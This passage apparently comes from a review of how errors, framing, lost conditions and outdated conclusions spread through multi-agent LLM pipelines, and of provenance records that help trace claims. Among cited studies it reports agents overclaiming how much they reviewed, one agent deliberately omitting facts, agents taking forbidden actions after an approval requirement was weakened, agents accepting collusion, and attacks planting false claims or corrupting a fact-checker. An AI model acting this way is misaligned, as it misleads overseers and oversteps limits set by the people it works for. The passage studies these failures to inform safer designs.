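Access to earlier outputs lets the third agent read the first agent's draft even if the second summarized it badly. The agents' stored knowledge probably matters more. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can use that knowledge to correct an error, so the data-processing limit does not restrict it to what earlier agents wrote. It has no such knowledge of an obscure company's costs. Natural errors may also be easier to correct when the next agent is a different model, which won't always share the first one's misconceptions. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors but don't report the results, which would have made the two studies easier to compare.

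The results differ less than the word "snowball" suggests. Even with no checks, the share of planted numbers in the financial pipeline fell from 96.8% to 60.7%, a ratio of 0.63. An individual error can grow larger or take more work to find, but a count of errors doesn't measure either change.

### Where to put a check

Singh and Pawar recommend checking the first handoff first, and they think a check just before the Reviewer achieves little for the effort. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *Sherlock*. Their system always checks the last step, then the first, and then any middle steps that its budget allows.

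Researchers introduced faults at every step of over 100 workflows, across more than 15,000 runs. Some faults altered an agent's instructions, some removed context and others replaced its output. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Later agents often corrected faults introduced in the middle steps. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable, but the number of agents that received a step's output made little difference.

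The two recommendations apply to different situations. In Singh and Pawar's study, all the errors entered at the first stage, so the first check had an advantage. It could not have caught an Analyst's bad division or a cause that the Writer invented. In Ro and colleagues' system, errors can arise at any step, and no later step can correct those made in the last one. Their checks can also revise an output and make later steps run again, so a late check can correct errors as well as detect them. However, checking every step is expensive. They found that a single check could cost up to 53 times as much as the step it examined.

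A developer could reasonably compare raw figures with the source before an agent transforms them, and also check the final report for errors that arose later. The final check needs access to the source and some way to send the report back.

The best place to show an agent the source again may be later in the chain than the best place for a check. Bu and colleagues tested pipelines in which one handoff discarded information. For all seven models on both sets of problems, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the later placement raised the score by 23.5 points, while the earlier one lowered it by 2.5. This makes sense, because anything an agent learns before a bad handoff still has to pass through it.

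Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, try to predict where a pipeline is weak by measuring each agent separately. They run the same task with and without an added error and compare how much each agent's input and output change. In the simplest case, each agent multiplies the error that reaches it by some factor. If three agents in a row have factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2, the final error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.54 times the original. The full method replaces the factors with matrices, which can represent one kind of error turning into another, and adds up the effects along every path.

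In tests with three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow, the predictions ranked conditions fairly well by their sensitivity to errors, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The method can also identify an agent whose output deteriorates more than its inputs explain. Giving retrieved evidence to that agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over a system with no retrieval, and used 16% more tokens. Some of that gain would probably have come from the evidence whichever agent received it.

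All these placements require something reliable for the check to compare against. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes a handoff check that has no access to the right answer. It verifies the message's signature and format, then tests whether the final decision meets every requirement in the message. This check is fast and can catch a decision that ignores a requirement, but it would pass an error like the $66 million if the message containing it were correctly signed and formatted.

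### Networks and false consensus

In a chain an error moves in one direction. In a network, where agents read one another's answers over several rounds, it can return to the agent that made it and appear to have support. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models this with the equation

H(t+1) = P(t) H(t) + ε(t).

H(t) lists each agent's rate of false claims in round t, P(t) describes how strongly each agent's errors affect the others, and ε(t) covers new errors and random variation. If P stays the same and no new errors appear, errors shrink toward zero when the largest absolute eigenvalue of P is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1.

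Suppose there are two agents, and each one's next error rate is 0.6 times the other's current rate. The largest eigenvalue is 0.6, so the errors fade. If each agent's next rate also includes 0.6 times its own current rate, the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 and the errors grow by 20% a round.

Jamshidi tested six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without interference, errors were rare and did not grow, with an amplification factor of 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. The factor rose to 1.28 when one agent inserted false claims, 1.12 when two agents coordinated their false claims, and 1.45 when the system's fact-checker favoured false claims.

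The factor also depended on the layout of the network. Under attack, it was 1.18 in a ring, where each agent has few neighbours, 1.37 when every agent could read every other, and 1.45 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Without a defence, the rate of false claims rose from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten, and from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve.

The model fits these results only loosely. Jamshidi also calculates a "reproduction number", the average total influence on each agent, and treats values below 1 as a sign that errors will fade. The ring had a value of 0.86, yet its errors grew by 18%. New errors entering in each round could explain the mismatch, but if so, a value below 1 does not guarantee safety.

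The network results show why agreement between agents can be poor evidence. Six agents reaching the same answer supports that answer if they worked independently, but if they read one another's answers, they may all be repeating one mistake. Jamshidi measures the spread of answers by their entropy, which is zero when all agents agree, and warns that low entropy combined with many false claims indicates a false consensus, which a check for agreement alone would not catch.

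External verification was the most effective single defence in these tests, reducing the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. But a corrupted fact-checker produced more amplification than either attack by the agents themselves.

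## How framing, omissions and outdated conclusions are handed on

An input can mislead a downstream agent even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the upstream agent now copies both cost figures correctly, $50 million last year and $60 million this year. According to the filing, $8 million of this year's costs went on a one-off legal settlement, without which costs would have risen only 4%. The downstream agent's conclusion depends on whether the upstream agent mentions the settlement in its note, how firmly it words its claims and what it puts first.

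### Omissions

If the note gives only the two totals, the downstream agent may well report that costs are growing 20% a year and forecast $72 million for next year. A checker that compares the note with the filing sentence by sentence will find support for everything in the note. To catch the omission, it would have to start from the filing and decide which points a reader needs, which is much harder.

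*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background was the main cause of misleading omissions in news previews. The topic rarely changed, and adding the missing background was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested whether a warning sign in a forged file is lost when one agent summarizes the file for another. An orchestrator that opened the file itself noticed that it did not show where its content came from, and almost never adopted the claim. When a weaker subagent read the file and reported back, its summary mentioned the missing source in only 96 of 180 cases, and the orchestrator adopted the claim 75 times. Delegating to a subagent as strong as the orchestrator did not raise the error rate, so the errors seem to come from the subagent's weakness rather than from delegation itself.

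A report can also leave out how much the agent read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use subagents with agents that were not allowed to, in 1,200 runs with six models. Those that had to use subagents covered more of the material, but when they didn't finish a review, their reports were still misleading about how much they had covered.

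Some omissions are deliberate. In *Trilemma* (2026), a DeepSeek agent wanted to explain a work assignment without revealing a colleague's personal reason for it. It reasoned, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Such an omission may be polite in an office, but a test for false claims would not detect it.

### Lost hedges and conditions

Suppose the filing says that costs may fall next year if a new plant opens on time, and the note says that costs will fall when the plant opens. A strict checker should reject the note's claim as unsupported, but a checker that looks only for contradictions will pass it, because nothing in the filing says that costs won't fall. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of deception between agents, likewise does not count "will trigger" as a false assertion where the documents have "may trigger", unless the documents say the opposite. This rule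 is sensible for counting lies, but it excludes most cases where an agent drops a hedge.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the certainty had changed. It changed in 38% to 64% of paraphrased scientific findings and in 44% to 75% of those rewritten as news. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paraphrase of a radiology report changed lung disease from a possible explanation for an abnormality to the explanation. People often disagree about such comparisons, so individual verdicts are unreliable, though the judge matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did.

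Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of news rewrites, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the largest GPT model tested did no better than the smallest. Combining instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty lowered the average share of news rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, which removed the bias but left many sentences wrong.

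Summaries can also widen a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A result about some people becomes a general statement. For example, "62% of patients in the trial improved" becomes "the drug helps patients".
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
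- A finding becomes a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts Peters and Chin-Yee used, 20% already contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. That rose to 80% when the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. The models' summaries of medical articles had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as expert-written summaries of the same articles. (If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, this odds ratio would imply 76% of the models'.) Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their results show how faithful the summaries were to the sources, not whether they were true.

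The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion there, mostly towards greater certainty. The studies used different models and measures, but developers still can't assume that a low temperature will preserve hedges.

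Losing a condition matters most when another agent is about to act. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. A search for the word "approval" would find it at every stage, so it would not show that approval was no longer being treated as a requirement.

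Sun and colleagues tested 1,296 cases in which the reviewer had correctly identified such an obstacle. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, no agent chose a forbidden action. When it left the matter for someone else to deal with, the requirement was weakened in 76.7% of handoffs, and agents chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. Repeated compression weakened the requirement in more handoffs (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in fewer cases (31.9%).

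They then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding the stop instruction, the missing approval, who could grant it and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. A prompt to check authorization worked almost as well (1.6%) but left the handoff unrepaired, so an agent further along would still receive the damaged version. They built the scenarios to put pressure on the requirement, and the basic instructions told agents that caveats did not block action. The rates therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in practice. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes the same loss with private information, where summaries keep a fact but drop the restriction on sharing it.

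### Order, emphasis and tone

A note could include the settlement but put it last, after a headline about a 20% rise and several lines on higher wages. Another could open with "most of the rise was a one-off settlement". If both notes contain the same facts, a method that scores sentences separately would give them the same score, but a downstream agent with room for one sentence would probably write a different one from each note.

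*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that a model's summary of several articles tends to adopt the vocabulary and argument of whichever came first. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the texts they summarized, and one small model changed 34.5%. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These models were small or older, but Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 summarization models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones.

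Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied how a slant passes from one agent to the next. Chains of three agents judged whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese politicians, on a seven-point scale rescaled to run from −1 to 1. All the agents had the same official evidence, and each passed its position and reasons to the next. The first agent also saw ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

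The comments moved the first agent by 0.171 towards recall, about half a step on the original scale. The second agent shifted by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, though neither had seen the comments. Each receiver tended to move back towards its own reading of the evidence.

Most of the slant passed through the written reasons. In a separate comparison, later agents drifted by 0.097 when they received the full message, 0.067 with only the reasons, and 0.021 with only the position and a confidence score. Only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so a check for borrowed claims would have found almost none. The other 95.1% still shifted by 0.147, and the reasons became more negative in tone in 28 of the 32 cases. There is no agreed answer on whether a politician should be recalled, so the shift is evidence of influence, not error.

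### Assumptions in a delegated task

An orchestrator can also pass misleading content to its subagent. Suppose it asks, "Which department was responsible for the overspending?" when the filing contains nothing about overspending. The subagent replies, correctly, that legal costs rose most, and the final report attributes overspending to the legal department. A checker would find support for the subagent's reply but would probably not test the question, because a question is not a claim.

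*Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, found that models add unsupported information to the queries they delegate, though they also do this when searching alone. It also found that information is lost when subagents report back. For example, if a subagent can't retrieve a GDP figure from the World Bank's website as requested, the orchestrator won't know unless the subagent says so. Instructing subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

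One remedy is to state the assumption openly, as in "I believe the company overspent; please check." *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which stating a user's assumption, instead of building it into the request, reduced unsupported tool calls. But in two of the three models, it also reduced justified calls.

### Repeated retelling

Small changes can add up when models repeatedly rewrite a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small Llama and Mistral models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver whose load wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the version after two rounds through Thai, the load had only damaged the car. After ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine in the story, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

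The number 50,000 appeared in every version, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A check that only searched for the number would have missed these changes. With news articles, factual accuracy fell about five times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. A hundred rounds of translation is far more than most pipelines involve, and these models date from 2023 and 2024.

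Belem and colleagues used shorter chains and newer models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology findings, 20% were stated with more certainty after one rewrite and 40% after five. Reductions in certainty did not grow in the same way, so the errors did not cancel out. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. People also introduced errors when they summarized one another's summaries of research papers in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), and the outcomes and conclusions degraded more than peripheral details.

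### Outdated conclusions

A note can also contain a conclusion that was right when an agent wrote it but is now outdated. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what happens when a parent agent corrects a conclusion but its child agent still inherits the old one.

In their example, a household has spent $40 and $30 on groceries and $50, $25 and $40 on dining. Dining is higher, at $115 against $70. An outdated note says that groceries are highest, which was true before the later dining entries. The child agent has to name the highest category, and has one of three inputs:

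- the list of spending alone;
- the list and a correct note, "Dining leads";
- the list, the correct note and between one and 32 copies of the outdated note.

The list is enough to answer the question in every case. Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did sums like this one and a counting task. The last two columns of the table give the change from the score with evidence alone:

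| Model size | Evidence alone (%) | With the correct note (points) | With the correct note and 32 outdated copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53 | +29 | 0 |
| 1.7B | 66 | +31 | −19 |
| 4B | 82 | +18 | +15 |
| 8B | 85 | +15 | +13 |
| 14B | 80 | +20 | +20 |

The 1.7B model would have done better with no inherited notes. Length and repetition do not explain this, because 32 copies of neutral text or of the correct note did no harm. Models of 4B and larger stayed well above their baselines.

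The larger models had apparently been rejecting outdated notes by comparing them with the correct note, not by redoing the sum from the list. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and left the evidence with 32 copies of the outdated one, the four models they tested this way, from 0.6B to 8B, followed the outdated note 69% to 97% of the time. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 85% to 10% and the 8B model's from 84% to 6%. This result is more worrying than the one with both notes present, since a parent agent may discover its mistake after the child agent has started work.

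Hu and Ramachandran call the range of model ability in which they found a net loss a "danger band", because the smallest and largest models showed none. The 0.6B model avoided a net loss only because its gain from the correct note offset the roughly 30 points it lost to the outdated copies. Among three Llama models, the smallest was harmed too, which looks more like a threshold than a band.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. With only one outdated copy, the 1.7B model was still 24 points above its baseline. Its loss at 32 copies came entirely from the sums, and in a smaller test that loss disappeared when the outdated copies came first instead of last. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not help.

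In a more realistic version, the parent model wrote both notes itself, including its running totals. A single outdated note lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 17 points, and 32 copies lowered it by 43. The 8B model's accuracy did not fall significantly. Only half of the 1.7B parents had reached the outdated conclusion and then corrected it. In those 30 cases, 32 copies still lowered accuracy by 26 points.

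On two sets of ordinary multi-step questions, no model fell significantly below its baseline. Leaving out the outdated copies still raised average accuracy, by 10 points on one set and 7 on the other, compared with 21 on the constructed tasks. These gains are an upper limit on what curation can do, because the researchers wrote the curated note, which always gave the right answer and never included the outdated one. A real parent agent cannot guarantee either.

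### Whole histories or curated notes

Developers disagree about whether an agent should inherit the whole history or a selected part of it. In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the post's first principle: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

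The best argument for this view is that an agent writing a summary cannot know what will matter later. A full history would still include both the legal settlement and the missing approval. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, gives the example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, whose parts may not fit together if separate agents build them without seeing each other's choices.

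Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from the same month, argues the opposite. A lead agent sends out subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context, and return only their main findings. Willison quotes the post's claim that "The essence of search is compression". Together the subagents can read more than any single agent could, and the lead agent doesn't have to work through their dead ends. Anthropic reported that this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on its internal research tests.

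Some of that gain may come from using more tokens. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, Anthropic's agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Tran and Kiela gave both designs the same reasoning budget and found little difference between them when that budget was moderate.

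The two positions were always closer than the titles suggest. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, points out that Cognition's own post proposes a separate model to compress long histories. In April 2026, Cognition revised its position and announced that it now used a few multi-agent designs in Devin (Cognition, 2026). ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes these as designs in which one agent does all the writing and others advise or review. According to the blog gu-log, one of them gives the reviewing agent a clean context, without the history behind the code.

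One good reason to withhold history from a reviewer is that it can pass on a slant as well as facts. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested whether a simulated trading agent would go along with collusion. The agent did so 18.3% of the time when the earlier conversation and the latest request were both neutral, and 40.7% of the time when only the earlier conversation was slanted.

The best evidence for keeping the full record comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Agents played small text games with hidden rules, eight attempts in a row, and scored up to five points per attempt. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average over the last four attempts, on the ten games where handoffs cost it most:

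| What the next player receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No handoff: the same agent continues | 4.24 |

Having the full record helped, and a new agent used it as well as the agent that had created it. But most of the loss from using notes disappeared when each writer could see the full record, even though the next player still received only 300 characters, so much of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Over all 56 games, the total loss was smaller, at 0.64 points. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered less of its loss when writers could see the full record (40%, compared with 70%).

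These results are compatible with Hu and Ramachandran's, because the two studies passed on different things. The game record contained what agents had seen and done, but not their reasoning. The household test added copies of a conclusion, and the outdated conclusion caused the harm. The curated notes also differed, since the correct note in the household test always gave the answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol's notes from the full record stated only 47% of the rules correctly in the 12 graded games.

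A developer could therefore store the original observations outside the agents' working context and have each new summary written from them, leaving out conclusions that later work has replaced. In the cost example, each note would be written from the filing rather than from the previous note. This takes storage, and whoever writes the summary has to read somewhat more, but the next agent's input doesn't get longer.

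## Recording where each claim came from

A person can check the note's $66 million against the filing only if they know the figure came from there. Provenance is a record of where a claim came from, what supports it and who changed it. Software can record some of this automatically, but deciding whether the evidence supports the claim takes judgment, which can be wrong.

### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the body that sets technical standards for the web, describes provenance in terms general enough to cover paintings and second-hand cars as well as documents. It has three basic types:

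- An entity is a thing, such as a filing, a note or a single figure.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Writing a summary is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or a program, so the term covers more than language-model agents.

Seven core relations connect them. The table applies them to the cost example:

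| Relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| used | Summarizing | Filing |
| wasGeneratedBy | Note | Summarizing |
| wasDerivedFrom | Note | Filing |
| wasAttributedTo | Note | Upstream agent |
| wasAssociatedWith | Summarizing | Upstream agent |
| wasInformedBy | Writing the report | Summarizing |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Upstream agent | The firm that runs it |

A graph of single figures is more useful for finding the error. Starting from the report and working backwards, it has these links:

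- The 32% in the report derives from the $66 million and the $50 million in the note.
- The $66 million in the note derives from the $60 million in the filing.
- The $50 million in the note derives from the $50 million in the filing.

A reader who doubts the 32% can follow the first link to the note, where the division is correct, and the second to the filing, where the figure is $60 million. The graph doesn't mark the error, so the reader still has to compare the two figures, but that is much less work than searching the filing for a percentage that isn't there. If the smallest entity in the record is a whole document, the reader also has to find the right line in the filing.

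Derivation is harder to establish than use or generation. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the upstream agent might open the filing and then write $66 million from its stored knowledge. The standard does not specify how to determine whether a derivation took place.

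### Event logs and evidence links

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. It distinguishes the record of how a run went from the record of which evidence supports which claim. A log can show that an agent retrieved a page and then wrote a sentence, but the order of events does not show that the page supports the sentence or even influenced the agent.

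Their survey compares systems on six points: the sources of the record, the items in it, the relations between them, its detail and timing, its format, and its purpose. The relations matter most here. There are nine, in four groups, and the cost example shows how they can come apart:

| Group | Relations | How to establish them | In the cost example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Mostly from the software's log | The upstream agent opened the filing and produced the note |
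| Content | Derive | Ask whether one text is a transformation of another | The $66 million is a miscopied $60 million |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually by changing an input and running the step again | With $60 million in the note, the report would have given 20% |
| Evidence | Support, contradict, invalidate | Read both texts and judge | The filing contradicts the $66 million |

The note derives from a filing that contradicts it, so a system that recorded only derivation would make the figure look well sourced.

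Wang and colleagues also sort links by origin. The software records some links, a model or a person infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for example by adding a citation. The researchers consider declared links the weakest. More detailed logging does not help with evidence links, because no log entry can show that a passage supports a claim. For agents that need auditing, they advise developers to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making runs replayable and on a consistent procedure for judging whether passages support claims.

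The survey identifies three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as verification and recovery. None of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalog tests the whole chain from evidence to final action. System descriptions rarely mention protection against someone editing the record. Wang and colleagues rated this coverage themselves, with no independent second rater. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

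### PROV-AGENT and LEDGER

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model with types for AI agents, prompts, model calls and responses. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper. The software then records each tool's inputs and outputs, each prompt and response, and the model's name and settings. It also links these records, so no model has to infer the links.

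Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses one. Each decision is an input to the next, so a bad choice at layer 2 could affect the rest of the print. A user who notices a strange decision can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later decisions that used it.

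The list shows which decisions the bad choice could have affected, but some of them might have been the same without it. The user also has to notice the strange decision first. Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the planned printing system, but did not measure how often the queries lead to the real cause of an error.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, start from the final claim and work towards its evidence. Their system runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and builds three layers:

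- Trace Records contain the messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary software extracts them from the transcript by fixed rules.
- Evidence Nodes group these records into units that a person can inspect, such as a command with its output, or a file.
- Workflow Nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result.

A language model builds the upper two layers. It also adds the links between items, including "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

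In one trial, GPT-5.5 added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how the library handles missing nodes, patched the function and added another test. The final message reported one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In the other trial, a reviewer could trace a claim about daily air pollution back through a plot and tables to the script and the original data.

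Kim and colleagues warn that the inferred structure can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check it. They do not report how often the links are wrong. In the cost example, a tracing model might add a "supports" link from the filing to the $66 million figure because the agent opened the filing just before writing it. A reader who trusted that link might not open the filing, and would then be worse off than with no link.

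### Sending the record along with the claim

The two systems above keep the record outside the conversation, for people to consult. A pipeline can also pass the record to each agent along with the claim. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026), Zijia Cao and Hanqing Dou tested this with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and ran each one through five agents in a row.

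The models were versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model in all five positions, and the mixed chain used each model once, in the order listed here. The agents received either the previous agent's text alone or the claim with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history. An output counted as equivalent to the original claim if a classifier judged that each implied the other.

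| Chain | Equivalent after stage 1 (%) | Equivalent after stage 5 (%) | Contradicts the claim after stage 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 74.73 | 62.67 | 11.37 |
| Same model, with records | 98.07 | 96.95 | 1.57 |
| Mixed models, text only | 93.53 | 31.33 | 20.67 |
| Mixed models, with records | 100.00 | 95.73 | 2.07 |

Without records, the mixed chain lost most of its claims. The largest drop, from 79.27% to 41.60%, came at the handoff from Llama to Mistral. The order of the models never changed, so the cause could be Mistral itself, its late position in the chain or the changes earlier models had made. By the end, 59% of the factual units in the text had no support in the original claim or the evidence, compared with 2.9% in the chain with records.

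The framework does not verify or block claims. No agent received new evidence, so a false claim that entered the mixed chain with a record would usually have come out unchanged, at best still marked as unsupported. In the cost example, the framework would help the $66 million figure reach the final report. Some of the contradictions that disappeared may have been corrections, since an output that contradicts an unsupported claim can be right.

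It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from provenance. Cao and Dou asked every agent for a "concise verified summary", although the agents could not verify anything. Agents with records returned the claim in a separate field, which probably encouraged them to copy it. Testing agents with that field but no provenance would show how much the record itself contributes.

In the mixed chain, Mistral preserved the whole record in only 64.60% of its outputs. Granite, the next and last agent, preserved it in 99.93%, but this figure compares Granite's output only with the record it received, so it does not show how many records survived the whole chain. Letting the software carry the record, so that the models never have to copy it, would avoid most of this loss.

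### Several reports from one source

Provenance also matters when several reports agree. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 4). The report moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, or about 94%.

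If the second report is a copy of the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim is true, so the probability should stay at 80%. Someone who mistakes the copy for an independent report will raise it to 94%, and to 98% if they make the same mistake with a third report. This could easily happen in a pipeline where three agents read the same note and each reports costs of $66 million.

The reports alone may not show whether they draw on independent evidence or repeat a single source. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that identical reports can justify different conclusions depending on their history, and that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports. Systems therefore need to record where reports came from as well as how many there are.

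In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were linked to a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed language models false claims about invented people. When given three identical reports instead of one, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims, up from 6%, and phi4 accepted 90%, up from 21%. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, both of which are small.

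With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of claims backed by three copies of one report fell from 76% to zero. That drop was too large, because three copies should count as much as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note did not help Gemini tell them apart.

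Software that compares wording can find some copies after the fact. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. Agents in a pipeline rewrite most of what they pass on, so it is safer to record the source when an agent first uses it.

Reports from one source are not always worthless copies, however. Two agents might read the same blurred scan and make different mistakes, in which case the second reading adds something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and dependence is the correlation between one report being right and another from the same source being right. The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source. The last column follows from their weights, starting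 from even odds:

| Dependence | Worth, in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.00 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65 |

For example, one report gives odds of 0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86. At a dependence of 0.3, three reports give odds of 1.86 to the power of 1.70, which is about 2.87, or a probability of 74%.

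The common instruction to count each source once is therefore right only for exact copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 test cases where the reports had separate errors, and on average it moved their answers further from the correct probability. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the errors were separate and helped when the reports were copies. A record that two reports share a source is useful, but the reader also needs some idea of how each report was derived from that source.

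A model may recognize that pages share a source and still not report it. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, gave twelve models sets of pages that repeated a claim about an invented subject. All the pages in each set depended on one weak source, such as a forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%.

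When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 cases as weak or circular. But when it summarized the pages and then answered from the summary alone, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching its own verdict to the summary as a label reduced this to 3. With correct labels from Claude Opus, four older OpenAI models called all of the well-supported claims established and none of the weak ones. Labels written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as labels in a structured data field.

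These labels had far more effect than the reliability labels on search results, which barely reduced adoption. This is probably because the answering models saw only a summary and a label, with no pages that might contradict the label. For the same reason, they had no protection against a wrong label. When a weaker model wrongly labelled the sources as independent, the answering models called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

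A label stating the conclusion seems to help a weak model more than the raw record does. GPT-4o-mini still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when it had the full graph of which page cited which, and none when it had a label for the type of source. But later agents can't check a label without the evidence behind it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In the longer version of the cost example, such a record would show that the Writer added "as the company expanded".

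### Citations attached afterwards

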